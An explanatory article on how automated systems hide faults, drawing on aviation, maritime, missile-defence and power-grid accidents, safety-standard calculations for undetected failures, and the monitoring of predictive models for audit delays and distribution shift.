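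The NTSB listed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The airline's manual did not treat an engine failure in cruise as an emergency. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, which ended safely.

The angle of the aircraft's control wheel already showed how much the autopilot was compensating for missing rudder correction. Boeing's training manual told pilots with a failed engine to adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly level, then disconnect the autopilot and finish the adjustment by hand. But the captain did not regularly look at the wheel, and because his hands were not on it, he did not feel it turn.

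### Too much automation or too little feedback?

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the fault in such an accident was poor feedback, not too much automation. In his view, the autopilot had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over the pilot's work, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or keep the crew informed as a colleague would.

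He supports this with a thought experiment in which the captain hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flying is just as automatic. But a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably mention it, and the crew would start looking for the reason.

Norman also describes a similar incident. An airliner was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot was correcting for the imbalance without alerting the crew. The flight engineer noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge and mentioned it before he understood it. That remark led the captain to look around the cockpit, and he saw that the control wheel was tilted to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

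Norman's argument is persuasive, but the China Airlines accident supports only a narrower version of it. He writes that the crew did not have enough time to find the cause after the autopilot reached its limit. According to the NTSB, the captain was fully aware of the engine problem, and the crew had more than three minutes to prevent the loss of control. They did not know how much authority the autopilot had left, so they would have learned little from another engine warning.

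The thought experiment also assumes a first officer who speaks up. Norman discusses a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain apparently became incapacitated. The first officer did not realise this, partly because the captain rarely answered him. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. These cases involved no automation, which supports Norman's claim that automation is not the underlying problem. They also show that a human partner doesn't guarantee good feedback.

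Norman argues that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A designer whose task is to hold the wings level has finished when they stay level. He thinks any competent programmer could add a warning for a particular problem, such as unusual wheel deflection. It is harder to build a system that detects problems nobody anticipated and reports them without becoming a nuisance, and in 1989 he thought nobody knew how to do it.

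The NTSB put more weight on having the pilot fly by hand, since the captain would then have felt the growing force himself. This works, but it takes up the pilot's attention just when an engine has failed. Boeing's procedure is a reasonable compromise, because the pilot takes over briefly, corrects the imbalance and then turns the autopilot back on. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman also warned that people become complacent when they supervise automation that mostly works.

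### Substitution: the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error to a GPS antenna cable that came loose about an hour after departure. The cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver automatically switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates position from a known starting point using the ship's speed, heading and elapsed time. The autopilot steered by these estimates until the ship ran aground, about 33 hours after the cable came loose.

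Let p₀ be the last known position, v the velocity given by the speed and heading instruments, and w the sideways drift that dead reckoning leaves out. After a time t, with both velocities steady,

estimated position = p₀ + vt

true position = p₀ + (v + w)t

so the error is wt. Wind and current were pushing the Royal Majesty towards the west-southwest. An error of 17 nautical miles in 33 hours corresponds to a drift of only about half a knot, which is hard to notice on a ship travelling at 14 knots or more.

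The receiver produced four signals when it lost the satellites, and none of them had any effect:

- It gave a series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch, that lasted one second in all.
- It showed the letters "SOL" and "DR", for an invalid satellite solution and dead reckoning, on a display about three inches high. This display was in the chart room behind the main console.
- It changed a marker in its data from "valid" to "invalid". The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read this marker.
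- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm. The installer had not connected one.

The officers understood the letters and had seen them before. They all testified that they had not seen them on this voyage, although they read coordinates from the receiver every hour to plot the ship's position on a chart. The hourly plot used the same wrong position as the automation, so it was not the independent check it appeared to be.

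The ship also had an alarm designed to detect bad position data. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both estimates used the same speed and heading instruments. Each left out the drift w, so they agreed while both moved away from the ship's true position.

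The crew had learned to trust this alarm more than they should have. Poor reception sometimes made the ship's position jump about on the display, which usually set off the alarm. The NTSB thinks the officers may have come to rely on the alarm and stopped checking the receiver's own display. A complete loss of signal was a worse fault, but it produced a smooth, believable track and did not set off the alarm.

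### The checks that could have saved the ship

The Royal Majesty also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated position from radio stations on land and could have revealed the error. It was working after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS receiver at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the last day and found a difference of about one mile. This is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the error would already have been about 14 nautical miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

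A depth alarm could also have helped. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbour. If set to 3 metres, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers discounted what they could see for themselves. The chief officer saw an object on radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but he did not confirm it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 nautical miles from the one he expected. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS display showed the ship on track. He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

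A logging device at the back of the bridge even kept a written record of the fault. It took its course and speed from the GPS receiver, and for most of the voyage it recorded a course that flipped between 197° and 000° and a constant speed of 12.7 knots, while the ship was heading 336°. Anyone who had compared the printout with the compass would have seen that something was wrong.

The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. Sharing the blame seems right, because careful watchkeeping would have prevented the grounding, but the design let a loose cable cause an error that nothing else would have caught.

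### Plausible but wrong input: XL Airways Germany 888T

On 27 November 2008 a crew flew an Airbus A320 from Perpignan in southern France to check its systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to Air New Zealand. BEA found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water a few days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the flight, and both vanes stuck at almost the same angle.

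The flight control computers compare the three readings, as the A330's computers do with airspeed. Suppose two sensors are stuck at 4° while the true angle rises to 15°. A rule that takes the middle value gives 4°, and so does one that discards the odd reading and averages the other two. Both rules can handle one bad sensor, but they exclude the good reading when two bad sensors agree.

The aircraft therefore stayed in normal law, which should have made it impossible to stall. The crew did not know that the sensors were stuck. The computers also used the angle of attack to calculate the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays, so those speeds were wrong too.

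One planned check was to slow the aircraft until the angle-of-attack protection took over. The crew did this at about 3,000 feet, much lower than the test programme intended, and waited for the protection, which could no longer act. The programme listed the speeds at which the protection should respond, but the crew did not use them to decide when to stop.

The stall warning still sounded, because it also used the working sensor. The crew applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had moved the horizontal part of the tail to a strongly nose-up position as the aircraft slowed, and the crew did not correct this. The nose rose steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

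A test of a protective function needs a stopping point that does not depend on that function. In this case, the crew needed a minimum speed at which they would recover whether or not the protection had acted, and enough height to do so. Similarly, an engineer testing whether a safeguard blocks a command that deletes files should run the command on a disposable copy.

### False satellite signals and terrain warnings

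Deliberate interference can also produce a plausible but wrong input. Jamming drowns out GPS signals, so the navigation system has to fall back on other sources. Spoofing sends imitation signals, which may cause the receiver to calculate a precise but incorrect position.

A false position can disable protective functions in other systems, such as an airliner's terrain warning system. This system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground and warns the crew of high ground ahead. If the position is false, it may issue a pull-up warning over open sea, or give no warning near a mountain because the false position is over flat land.

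A crew that has heard several false warnings may switch off the warning function or stop believing it, so it may not protect them when the danger is real. The effects of spoofing can continue after the aircraft has left the area where it occurs if the aircraft's systems have stored the false data.

A second GPS receiver offers little protection, because the same false signals reach both. A radio altimeter is more useful, since it measures height above the ground directly, without satellites. But it measures straight down rather than ahead, so it may give little warning of a steep slope.

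### Show how hard the controller is working

China Airlines 006 suggests displaying the controller's effort as well as its result. If u is the present correction and u_max the largest one available, the useful figure is the share of authority in use:

r = |u| / u_max

A warning at r = 50% would have come on at least 33 seconds before the 747's autopilot reached its limit, and at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. A forecast of the time remaining would have been less reliable. In the 30 seconds around the flameout, the wheel moved about 13°. At that rate it would have reached its limit 7 seconds later, but it took 33.

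The same idea works outside aviation. A lane-keeping system could show that it is constantly steering against a pull to one side, which might mean a soft tyre. A web service that automatically retries failed requests may report normal results while its connection gets worse, so engineers should also watch the number of retries.

The main drawback is false alarms, because gusts and crosswinds also demand effort. Averaging over a longer time removes some false alarms but delays the real warning. The operator also has to notice the display. Norman took part in an informal NASA simulator re-enactment of the fuel leak, and the flight engineer missed the tilted wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident.

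Showing the automation's effort cannot reveal a fault that requires no extra effort. For example, following the wrong track took no unusual effort from the Royal Majesty's autopilot.

### Label where each value comes from

A position from satellites and a position from dead reckoning look the same on a screen, so each should carry a label giving its source and whether it is valid. The label should stay with the position wherever it is sent or displayed. On the Royal Majesty, the label appeared only in the chart room, and the main console switched to dead reckoning without any visible change.

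A label helps only if every device in the chain interprets it the same way. The shared data standard had no code for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning, so Raytheon, the receiver's manufacturer, designed it to keep identifying the data as GPS but mark them invalid. STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop transmitting. Each choice made some sense on its own, but together they hid the fault. The NTSB thought STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the validity marker, which was part of a standard the company claimed to support.

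A cautiously designed receiving device would treat a missing or unfamiliar label as invalid. Some older equipment would then be unusable until somebody updated it, and owners may be unwilling to pay for the update.

Labels also work only if the source can detect its own fault. The frozen sensors near Perpignan would have carried the label "valid", and so would a position that a receiver calculated from spoofed signals.

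### Compare sources that can disagree

Comparing two sources reveals only the errors they do not share. If two instruments have errors e₁ and e₂, the difference between their readings is e₁ − e₂, which is zero when both are wrong by the same amount. This is why the Royal Majesty's position alarm did not sound. Before relying on a comparison, a designer should trace each source back to look for a common instrument, cable, power supply, piece of software or maintenance task, such as the single rinse that was the common cause near Perpignan.

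The NTSB recommended that ships compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew to large differences. GPS and Loran-C positions normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda, so suppose the alarm was set to sound at two miles. If the drift of half a knot was steady, the alarm would have gone off after roughly two to six hours, depending on the direction of the normal difference, and at least 27 hours before the grounding. A tighter limit would have triggered the alarm sooner but would have caused false alarms near Bermuda.

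A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. A third sensor allows a vote, but the majority can be wrong. A system that rejects a sensor should therefore tell the operator that the sensors disagree, and should not treat the vote as proof that the rejected sensor has failed.

Physics can provide another independent check. In steady level flight, lift must equal weight, and lift is proportional to the square of the speed multiplied by the *lift coefficient*, which increases with the angle of attack until the wing stalls. If an aircraft slows from 200 knots to 150 with the same flap setting, the coefficient must rise by a factor of (200/150)², or about 1.8. An angle-of-attack reading that stays constant throughout must be wrong, even if a second sensor gives the same reading. This check needs no extra sensor, but it needs accurate values for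 weight, speed and flap position. It is also of little use in steady cruise, when even a healthy sensor's reading hardly changes.

Even instruments that agree do not help an operator who disbelieves them. The three attitude indicators on China Airlines 006 all showed the same thing, but the pilots decided the instruments were at fault.

### Inject frozen and false values

*Fault injection* means feeding a system bad inputs, or disabling parts of it, to see what happens. In failure modes and effects analysis, a related method done on paper, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. The NTSB concluded that such an analysis would probably have exposed the weaknesses of the Royal Majesty's bridge system. It recommended repeating the analysis when connected equipment changes, since installations often differ from one ship to the next.

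The three accidents and the GPS example suggest the following tests:

| Fault to inject | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost input | Unplug the GPS antenna | Every display of position shows the new source |
| One frozen value | Hold one angle-of-attack reading constant while the speed falls | The system reports the sensor |
| Two frozen values that agree | Hold two of the three readings at the same angle | The system reports a disagreement and does not rely on the pair |
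| Slow drift | Add a sideways current of half a knot | A comparison alarm sounds |
| False but precise value | Shift the GPS position by 10 miles | The terrain warning system marks its position as doubtful |
| Growing load | Gradually reduce the thrust on one side | A warning appears well before the autopilot reaches its limit |

The last column concerns what the operator learns, because a test that judges only the system's performance can pass a dangerous design. With the antenna unplugged and a drift of half a knot, the Royal Majesty would have taken about 13 minutes to stray 200 metres from its track, so a ten-minute trial would have shown excellent steering. The test should also include ordinary operators, to see whether they notice a signal that the engineers know to look for.

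The number of tests grows quickly when faults are combined. A system with 20 inputs and five kinds of fault for each has 100 single faults but 4,750 pairs, before the tester varies their timing. Few teams can test every pair, so it makes sense to begin with faults that could share a cause, such as those in sensors that the same crew washes or receivers that use the same signals. Simulators are the safest place for these tests, but they may leave out the connection that makes two parts fail together. For example, a simulator that models each angle-of-attack sensor separately would not freeze two at once unless the tester programmed it to.

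## Calculating how long a loss can stay undetected

Fault injection shows whether a fault would stay hidden, but not for how long. The duration depends mainly on how often somebody checks. Engineers have a standard way to calculate it for hardware, and part of the method also applies to AI models.

### Why a standby protection can be dead for months

Some protective functions are used only in an emergency. For example, a valve that must close if a gas pipeline ruptures may stay open for years. If corrosion jams it open, gas flows as before, and the fault shows only when somebody tries to close it. A valve that closes by mistake is much easier to notice, because the gas stops.

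Testing is therefore one of the main ways to find these faults. Willis Towers Watson's *How to ensure critical element dependability?* describes a British study of emergency shutdown valves on risers, the pipes that connect offshore platforms to the seabed. About 180 valves failed in the seven years to March 2014, and two thirds of the failures occurred during testing. Many of those valves had presumably stopped working earlier, and the test was the first attempt to move them since.

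### Detected and undetected failures

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic systems that perform safety functions. Its calculations rely on a few terms:

- A *dangerous detected failure* disables a protective function, and the system's own checks reveal it.
- A *dangerous undetected failure* disables a protective function without those checks revealing it.
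- *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the automatic checks detect.
- A *proof test* is a periodic test that looks for the failures the automatic checks miss. As Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, explains, the aim is to find and repair them so that the equipment performs as if new.
- A *common-cause failure* disables two or more channels through a single cause, where a channel is a set of parts that can perform the function by itself.

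The pipeline valve's electronics can check their own wiring every second, but only a proof test that moves the valve can show whether corrosion has jammed it.

A failure should count as detected only if someone who can act on it finds out. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver detected the loss of the satellite signal immediately, but the officers did not learn of it before the ship ran aground. In the calculations below, such a failure counts as undetected.

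### The average for one channel

Suppose that dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and that a proof test every T hours finds and repairs all of them. Just after a test, the probability that the protection is dead is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore rises in almost a straight line from 0 to λT, and its average is half the final value:

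PFD_avg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

This is the *average probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the protection will not work if an emergency comes at a random moment.

For example, let the valve and its electronics have a dangerous failure rate of 2.5 per million hours, or about one failure in 46 years. With 60% diagnostic coverage, the automatic checks miss 40% of these failures, so λ is 1 per million hours. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and

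PFD_avg = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

With 90% coverage, λ falls to 0.25 per million hours and the result is about 0.0011. Raising coverage from 60% to 90% therefore has the same effect as testing four times as often.

An average of 0.0044 corresponds to about 38 hours a year without protection per valve, but those hours are concentrated in a few valves. In a fleet of 1,000 such valves, about nine would fail undetected in a year. Each failure would go undetected for six months on average, and the longest for nearly a year.

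The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the full formula, which also includes repair time. If every repair takes eight hours, this adds about 0.00002 to the total in the example with 60% coverage. Detected failures are more than half of all dangerous failures, but they contribute less than 0.3% of the total because each lasts hours instead of months.

The simple formula suits protections that people rarely need. The definitions in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998) reserve this kind of average for systems in "low demand mode", which face no more than one demand a year and no more than two per proof test. If emergencies come more often than tests, an emergency is likely to reveal the failure before a test does.

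### When the proof test misses something

The formula assumes that each test returns the protection to its original condition, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* calls the "as good as new" assumption. This is often too optimistic. For example, a test that closes the valve only halfway, to avoid interrupting the gas supply, can't show whether the valve can close completely.

Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the otherwise undetected failures, and the rest remain until the owner replaces the valve after ten years. With λ at 1 per million hours, the average over those ten years becomes

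0.9 × λ × 8,760 / 2 + 0.1 × λ × 87,600 / 2 ≈ 0.0039 + 0.0044 = 0.0083

The 10% of failures that the test misses add more risk than the 90% it finds. Testing every month would reduce the risk from the failures the test finds, but not from those it misses. An owner in this position would do better to improve the test than to run it more often.

### Why a second identical channel helps less than expected

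Two valves in series give better protection, since either one can stop the gas. If they fail independently, the probability that both are dead t hours after a test is about (λt)², and the average over the test interval is λ²T²/3. In the example this is about 0.000026, or roughly 170 times better than one valve. (Squaring 0.0044 gives a slightly lower figure, which is wrong because both valves are most likely to be dead late in the same interval.)

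But identical valves share a manufacturer, a climate and a maintenance crew. Engineers represent this with the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of failures that come from a cause affecting every channel. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) gives the example of overheating in an area where three flow sensors vote on a reading, which can disable all three at once. Shared failures behave like those of a single channel, so the average for two channels is approximately

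PFD_avg = (1 − β)²λ²T²/3 + βλT/2

| Share of failures with a common cause | PFD_avg for two valves | Improvement over one valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000026 | 170 times |
| 2% | 0.00011 | 39 times |
| 5% | 0.00024 | 18 times |
| 10% | 0.00046 | 10 times |

Even at 2%, shared causes account for most of the risk. Adding more identical valves would barely help, because the last term does not depend on the number of valves. With β at 5%, the system could never be more than 20 times better than a single valve, however many were added.

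Using different designs or separate maintenance crews can reduce β. Testing the valves at different times also shortens the time a shared failure can stay undetected. If the crew tests one valve in January and the other in July, and always checks both when it finds a fault, that time is at most six months instead of a year. However, β is usually an estimate. The guidelines in IEC (2000) derive it from scoring tables, so it depends partly on the judgement of the person who fills them in.

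### The latent-fault metric for cars

Car makers use a related measure from ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions. A *latent fault* does no harm by itself but can cause harm in combination with another fault. For example, a monitor that would have caught a steering fault may be broken. The fault counts as latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver does not notice it within a specified time.

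The *latent-fault metric* leaves out faults that can cause harm directly, which have their own metric, and measures how many of the others stay hidden:

LFM = 1 − λ_latent / (λ_total − λ_direct)

Here λ_total is the failure rate of all the safety-related hardware, λ_direct is the rate of faults that can cause harm directly, and λ_latent is the rate of latent faults. If the rates are 500, 20 and 48 per billion hours, the metric is 1 − 48/(500 − 20), or 90%, which is the standard's target for its most demanding safety level.

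The remaining 10% of faults might last until the next service or for the life of the car, because the metric is a percentage and does not measure time. The metric also counts a fault as covered if the manufacturer expects the driver to notice it. The pilots of Asiana 214 missed a mode change on a display in front of them, so a manufacturer should test that expectation with ordinary drivers.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

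The valve calculation treats failure as random, but in the Patriot air defence system the loss grew at a fixed rate from the moment the system started running.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

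After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the time and the missile's speed to predict where the missile would appear next. The system then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision.

One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. GAO does not show the conversion itself, but its figures match a computer that keeps 23 binary places and cuts off the rest. Since 0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, the computer would store 838,860 and lose 0.8/2²³, or about 0.000000095 seconds, for every tenth of a second counted. After 100 hours the clock has counted 3,600,000 tenths, so the error is

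3,600,000 × 0.000000095367 ≈ 0.3433 s

The same calculation reproduces the clock errors in GAO's table:

| Running time | Tenths of a second counted | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Two of GAO's other figures are inconsistent. The table gives the computer's time after 100 hours as 359,999.6667 seconds, which would mean an error of 0.3333 seconds. The correct value is 359,999.6567, so this looks like a misprint. The shifts in metres also imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s, while GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, or about 1,680 m/s. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres.

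A prediction depends on the time between two radar detections, so if the computer converted both times in the same way, their errors would almost cancel. A shift of hundreds of metres suggests that different parts of the program converted time differently, but GAO does not discuss this in its explanation.

The main conclusion still holds because it rests on measurements. Israeli forces had recorded a 20% shift of the range gate after eight hours. The shift grew steadily, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, at which point the Patriot could not track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so it had probably been unable to stop a Scud for about 80 of them.

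The US Army had most of what it needed to prevent this. The Patriot's project office received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February, but the software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the system would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds.

On 21 February the office did warn users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target. They did not use the Israeli data to calculate the limit, although it takes one line:

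8 hours × 50% / 20% = 20 hours

An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20%. The designers had expected the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, so its safe operating envelope had an unwritten time limit. A short acceptance test would not have revealed this limit, since the shift after one hour was only seven metres. American commanders had also decided not to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The first warning therefore came from an ally that did use recorders.

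### The alarm failure in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had lost the alarms in its control room without the operators realising it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* gives the times:

- **14:14.** The last valid alarm arrives. The alarm software then stalls while processing an event and produces nothing more.
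- **14:27.** A high-voltage line disconnects and reconnects. A neighbouring utility calls about it five minutes later, but the FirstEnergy operator has no alarm and dismisses the report.
- **14:41.** The server running the alarm software fails. A backup takes over the stalled program and fails as well, at 14:54.
- **15:05.** FirstEnergy loses a major line, again without an alarm.
- **15:08.** Computer staff restart the main server. Its startup checks show every process running, but the alarms are still frozen.
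- **15:42.** A control room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working.
- **About 16:06.** The failures start to cascade across the region.

The alarms had been out for almost an hour and a half before an operator reported the failure. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements, which still appeared on the operators' screens, though the screens were very slow at times. An operator who searched the displays could have found the lost lines. But operators rely on alarms to know when to look, and they took the silence to mean that the grid was fine.

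The backup server could have protected the alarms against a hardware fault in the first server, but it took over the same stalled program and failed from this common cause after 13 minutes. The restart at 15:08 was in effect a proof test, but it missed the fault because it checked only whether the program was running. A better test would have created a false event and checked that an alarm appeared on an operator's desk.

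Automatic messages had alerted the computer staff to the server failures, but the staff did not know that the alarms had stopped as well. The Task Force found no sign that they told the control room about the servers, and the operators were unaware of the failures.

The Task Force points out that an alarm system can signal its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's did not. One way to do this is to send a test alarm every five minutes and have a separate timer sound if it does not arrive. With such a test, the operators would have known of the failure by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before the loss at 15:05. They would still have had to search many displays by hand, so an earlier warning might not have prevented the blackout.

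*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the grid's reliability council, NERC, traces the causes to the decisions of people and organisations, and specifically rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. That is reasonable, but running a control room without a check on its alarms was also a decision.

Maintenance can also leave a protection switched off. On the same day, the regional organisation overseeing FirstEnergy had trouble with the software that estimated the state of the grid. An analyst turned off the software's automatic schedule to find the problem, fixed the problem shortly after 13:00, and went to lunch without turning the schedule back on. His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. The formula λT/2 leaves out such mistakes because it assumes that every test or repair leaves the protection working.

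### Treating audits of AI models as proof tests

A periodic audit of an AI model has a similar purpose to a proof test. If audits take place every A days and a harmful change is equally likely on any day, the change will on average wait A/2 days for the next audit. There is usually also a detection delay, d, before the evidence is available and someone has analysed it. The mean undetected time is therefore

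A/2 + d

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Nobody can score a prediction until those 30 days have passed, so d is at least 30. With an audit every 30 days, a harmful change stays undetected for about 45 days on average, and for up to 60. Weekly audits would reduce the average only to about 34 days. To shorten the average much further, the hospital needs a signal that arrives sooner, such as a check on the model's inputs.

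If the model makes 200 predictions a day and the change adds three percentage points to its error rate, it will make about 200 × 0.03 × 45 = 270 extra errors in the 45 days before the hospital finds out.

An audit can also miss the change, particularly if it looks at few cases. If each audit catches the change with probability p, independently of the others, the mean undetected time becomes

A/2 + d + A(1 − p)/p

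With p at 50%, the hospital's average rises from 45 days to 75.

Automatic checks on a model correspond to diagnostic coverage. For example, a check that rejects laboratory results in the wrong units can catch the error on the day it starts. The audit therefore matters mainly for problems that no automatic check covers.

### Where the analogy fails

The formula A/2 + d gives the length of a loss once it has happened. Calculating how much of the time a model is degraded, as PFD_avg does for a valve, also requires a failure rate, and a good estimate of that rate is seldom available. Engineers can estimate how often corrosion and worn circuits cause failures from large numbers of similar parts, but distribution shift comes from particular events, such as a new scanner, a change in coding rules or an epidemic. A model that has gone two years without a problem may lose accuracy on the day the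 hospital replaces its laboratory system.

The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 similarly separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, such as software design errors, and notes that the part of safety that depends on systematic failures usually cannot be quantified. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, adds definitions for artificial intelligence, but these do not provide a failure rate.

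The average wait of A/2 assumes that a change is equally likely at any point between audits. If a team audits its model at the start of each month and installs updates the next day, a harmful update will go unnoticed for almost the whole month. The team can avoid this by auditing after every known change as well as on a schedule, but changes it isn't told about can still go unnoticed until the next audit.

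Drift may also have no clear moment of failure, unlike a valve that fails to close. A model may lose half a percentage point of accuracy each month, so the developer has to choose a limit, and the undetected time starts when accuracy falls below it. If the decline is steady, the Patriot calculation is a better guide than λT/2. A model that is three points above its limit and loses half a point a month will reach the limit in six months, so an audit that reports by then can prevent the loss instead of measuring how long it lasted. Real drift is rarely so regular, so the forecast needs frequent revision.

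Finally, copies of a model do not fail independently. In a fleet of 1,000 valves, about four will be dead at any moment, and the others will still work. If 1,000 hospitals use the same model and the supplier sends them all a faulty update, every copy has the fault at once. Comparing the hospitals' results would then show nothing unusual.

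## Detecting when a predictive model has left its tested conditions

Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a predictive model outside its tested conditions keeps producing predictions on time and in the expected format, so monitoring that checks only for outages will show a healthy service. Finding the problem requires examining the model's inputs, its predictions or the actual outcomes.

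### Why the model still answers

Most classifiers calculate a score for each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studies such a classifier for microscope images of tissue. It compares each image with a description of tumour tissue and a description of normal tissue, and picks the closer match. It cannot answer "neither", so it would pick one of the two even for a photograph of a car.

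The answer can also be very confident. Suppose a simple model estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from the lactate level x in a patient's blood, in millimoles per litre:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.8x))

The model gives a patient with a level of 2 a risk of about 8%. When the laboratory switches to reporting in milligrams per decilitre, the same blood sample reads 18, and the model gives a risk of 99.997%. Few patients in its training data had a level near 18, so the model extends the trend from lower values, and its formula always moves the predicted risk closer to 100% as the reading rises.

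A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, note that models calibrated on one source of data are rarely calibrated on a new one. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model is still within its tested conditions.

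### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let x stand for the inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, and y for the true outcome, which researchers call the *label*. Distribution shift can then take three basic forms:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of inputs, P(x), while the chance of each outcome for given inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a hospital opens a ward for older patients. It admits more 85-year-olds, but the risk for an 85-year-old with given test results has not changed.
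- *Label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is, P(y), while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(x|y), stay the same. For example, Covid-19 becomes rarer, but the X-rays of people who have it look as they did before.
- *Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x), so the same inputs now mean something different. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learned to predict deaths from Covid-19 before vaccines existed. After vaccination it would overestimate the risk, because a patient with the same recorded inputs would be more likely to survive.

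Disease prevalence can change quickly. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, 20.4% of the X-rays that an AI tool scored in one week of November 2020 came from patients with Covid-19, compared with 4.8% between January and March 2021. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the later one included only X-rays that triggered the tool's decision support.

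Real changes often mix the three forms. For instance, a new laboratory test may change both the typical readings and what a given reading means.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data plausibly came from the same source. The team keeps a reference sample from a period when the model worked well, collects a recent sample and calculates how much the two differ. The test raises an alarm if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than, say, 5% of the time.

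For a single number such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of patients below each age in the old and new samples and takes the largest gap. For images or many variables at once, the team can train a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If that model does better than guessing, the two samples differ.

These tests assume that the reference sample covers normal variation, including the seasons. They use only the inputs, x, so they cannot detect concept drift that occurs without a change in the inputs. Testing each variable separately can also miss a change in how variables combine.

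They also cannot show whether a change does any harm. Guan and Zhou used 33,560 images from three hospitals with the same scanner as their reference, and compared them with images from two hospitals that used other scanners. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random normal one. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

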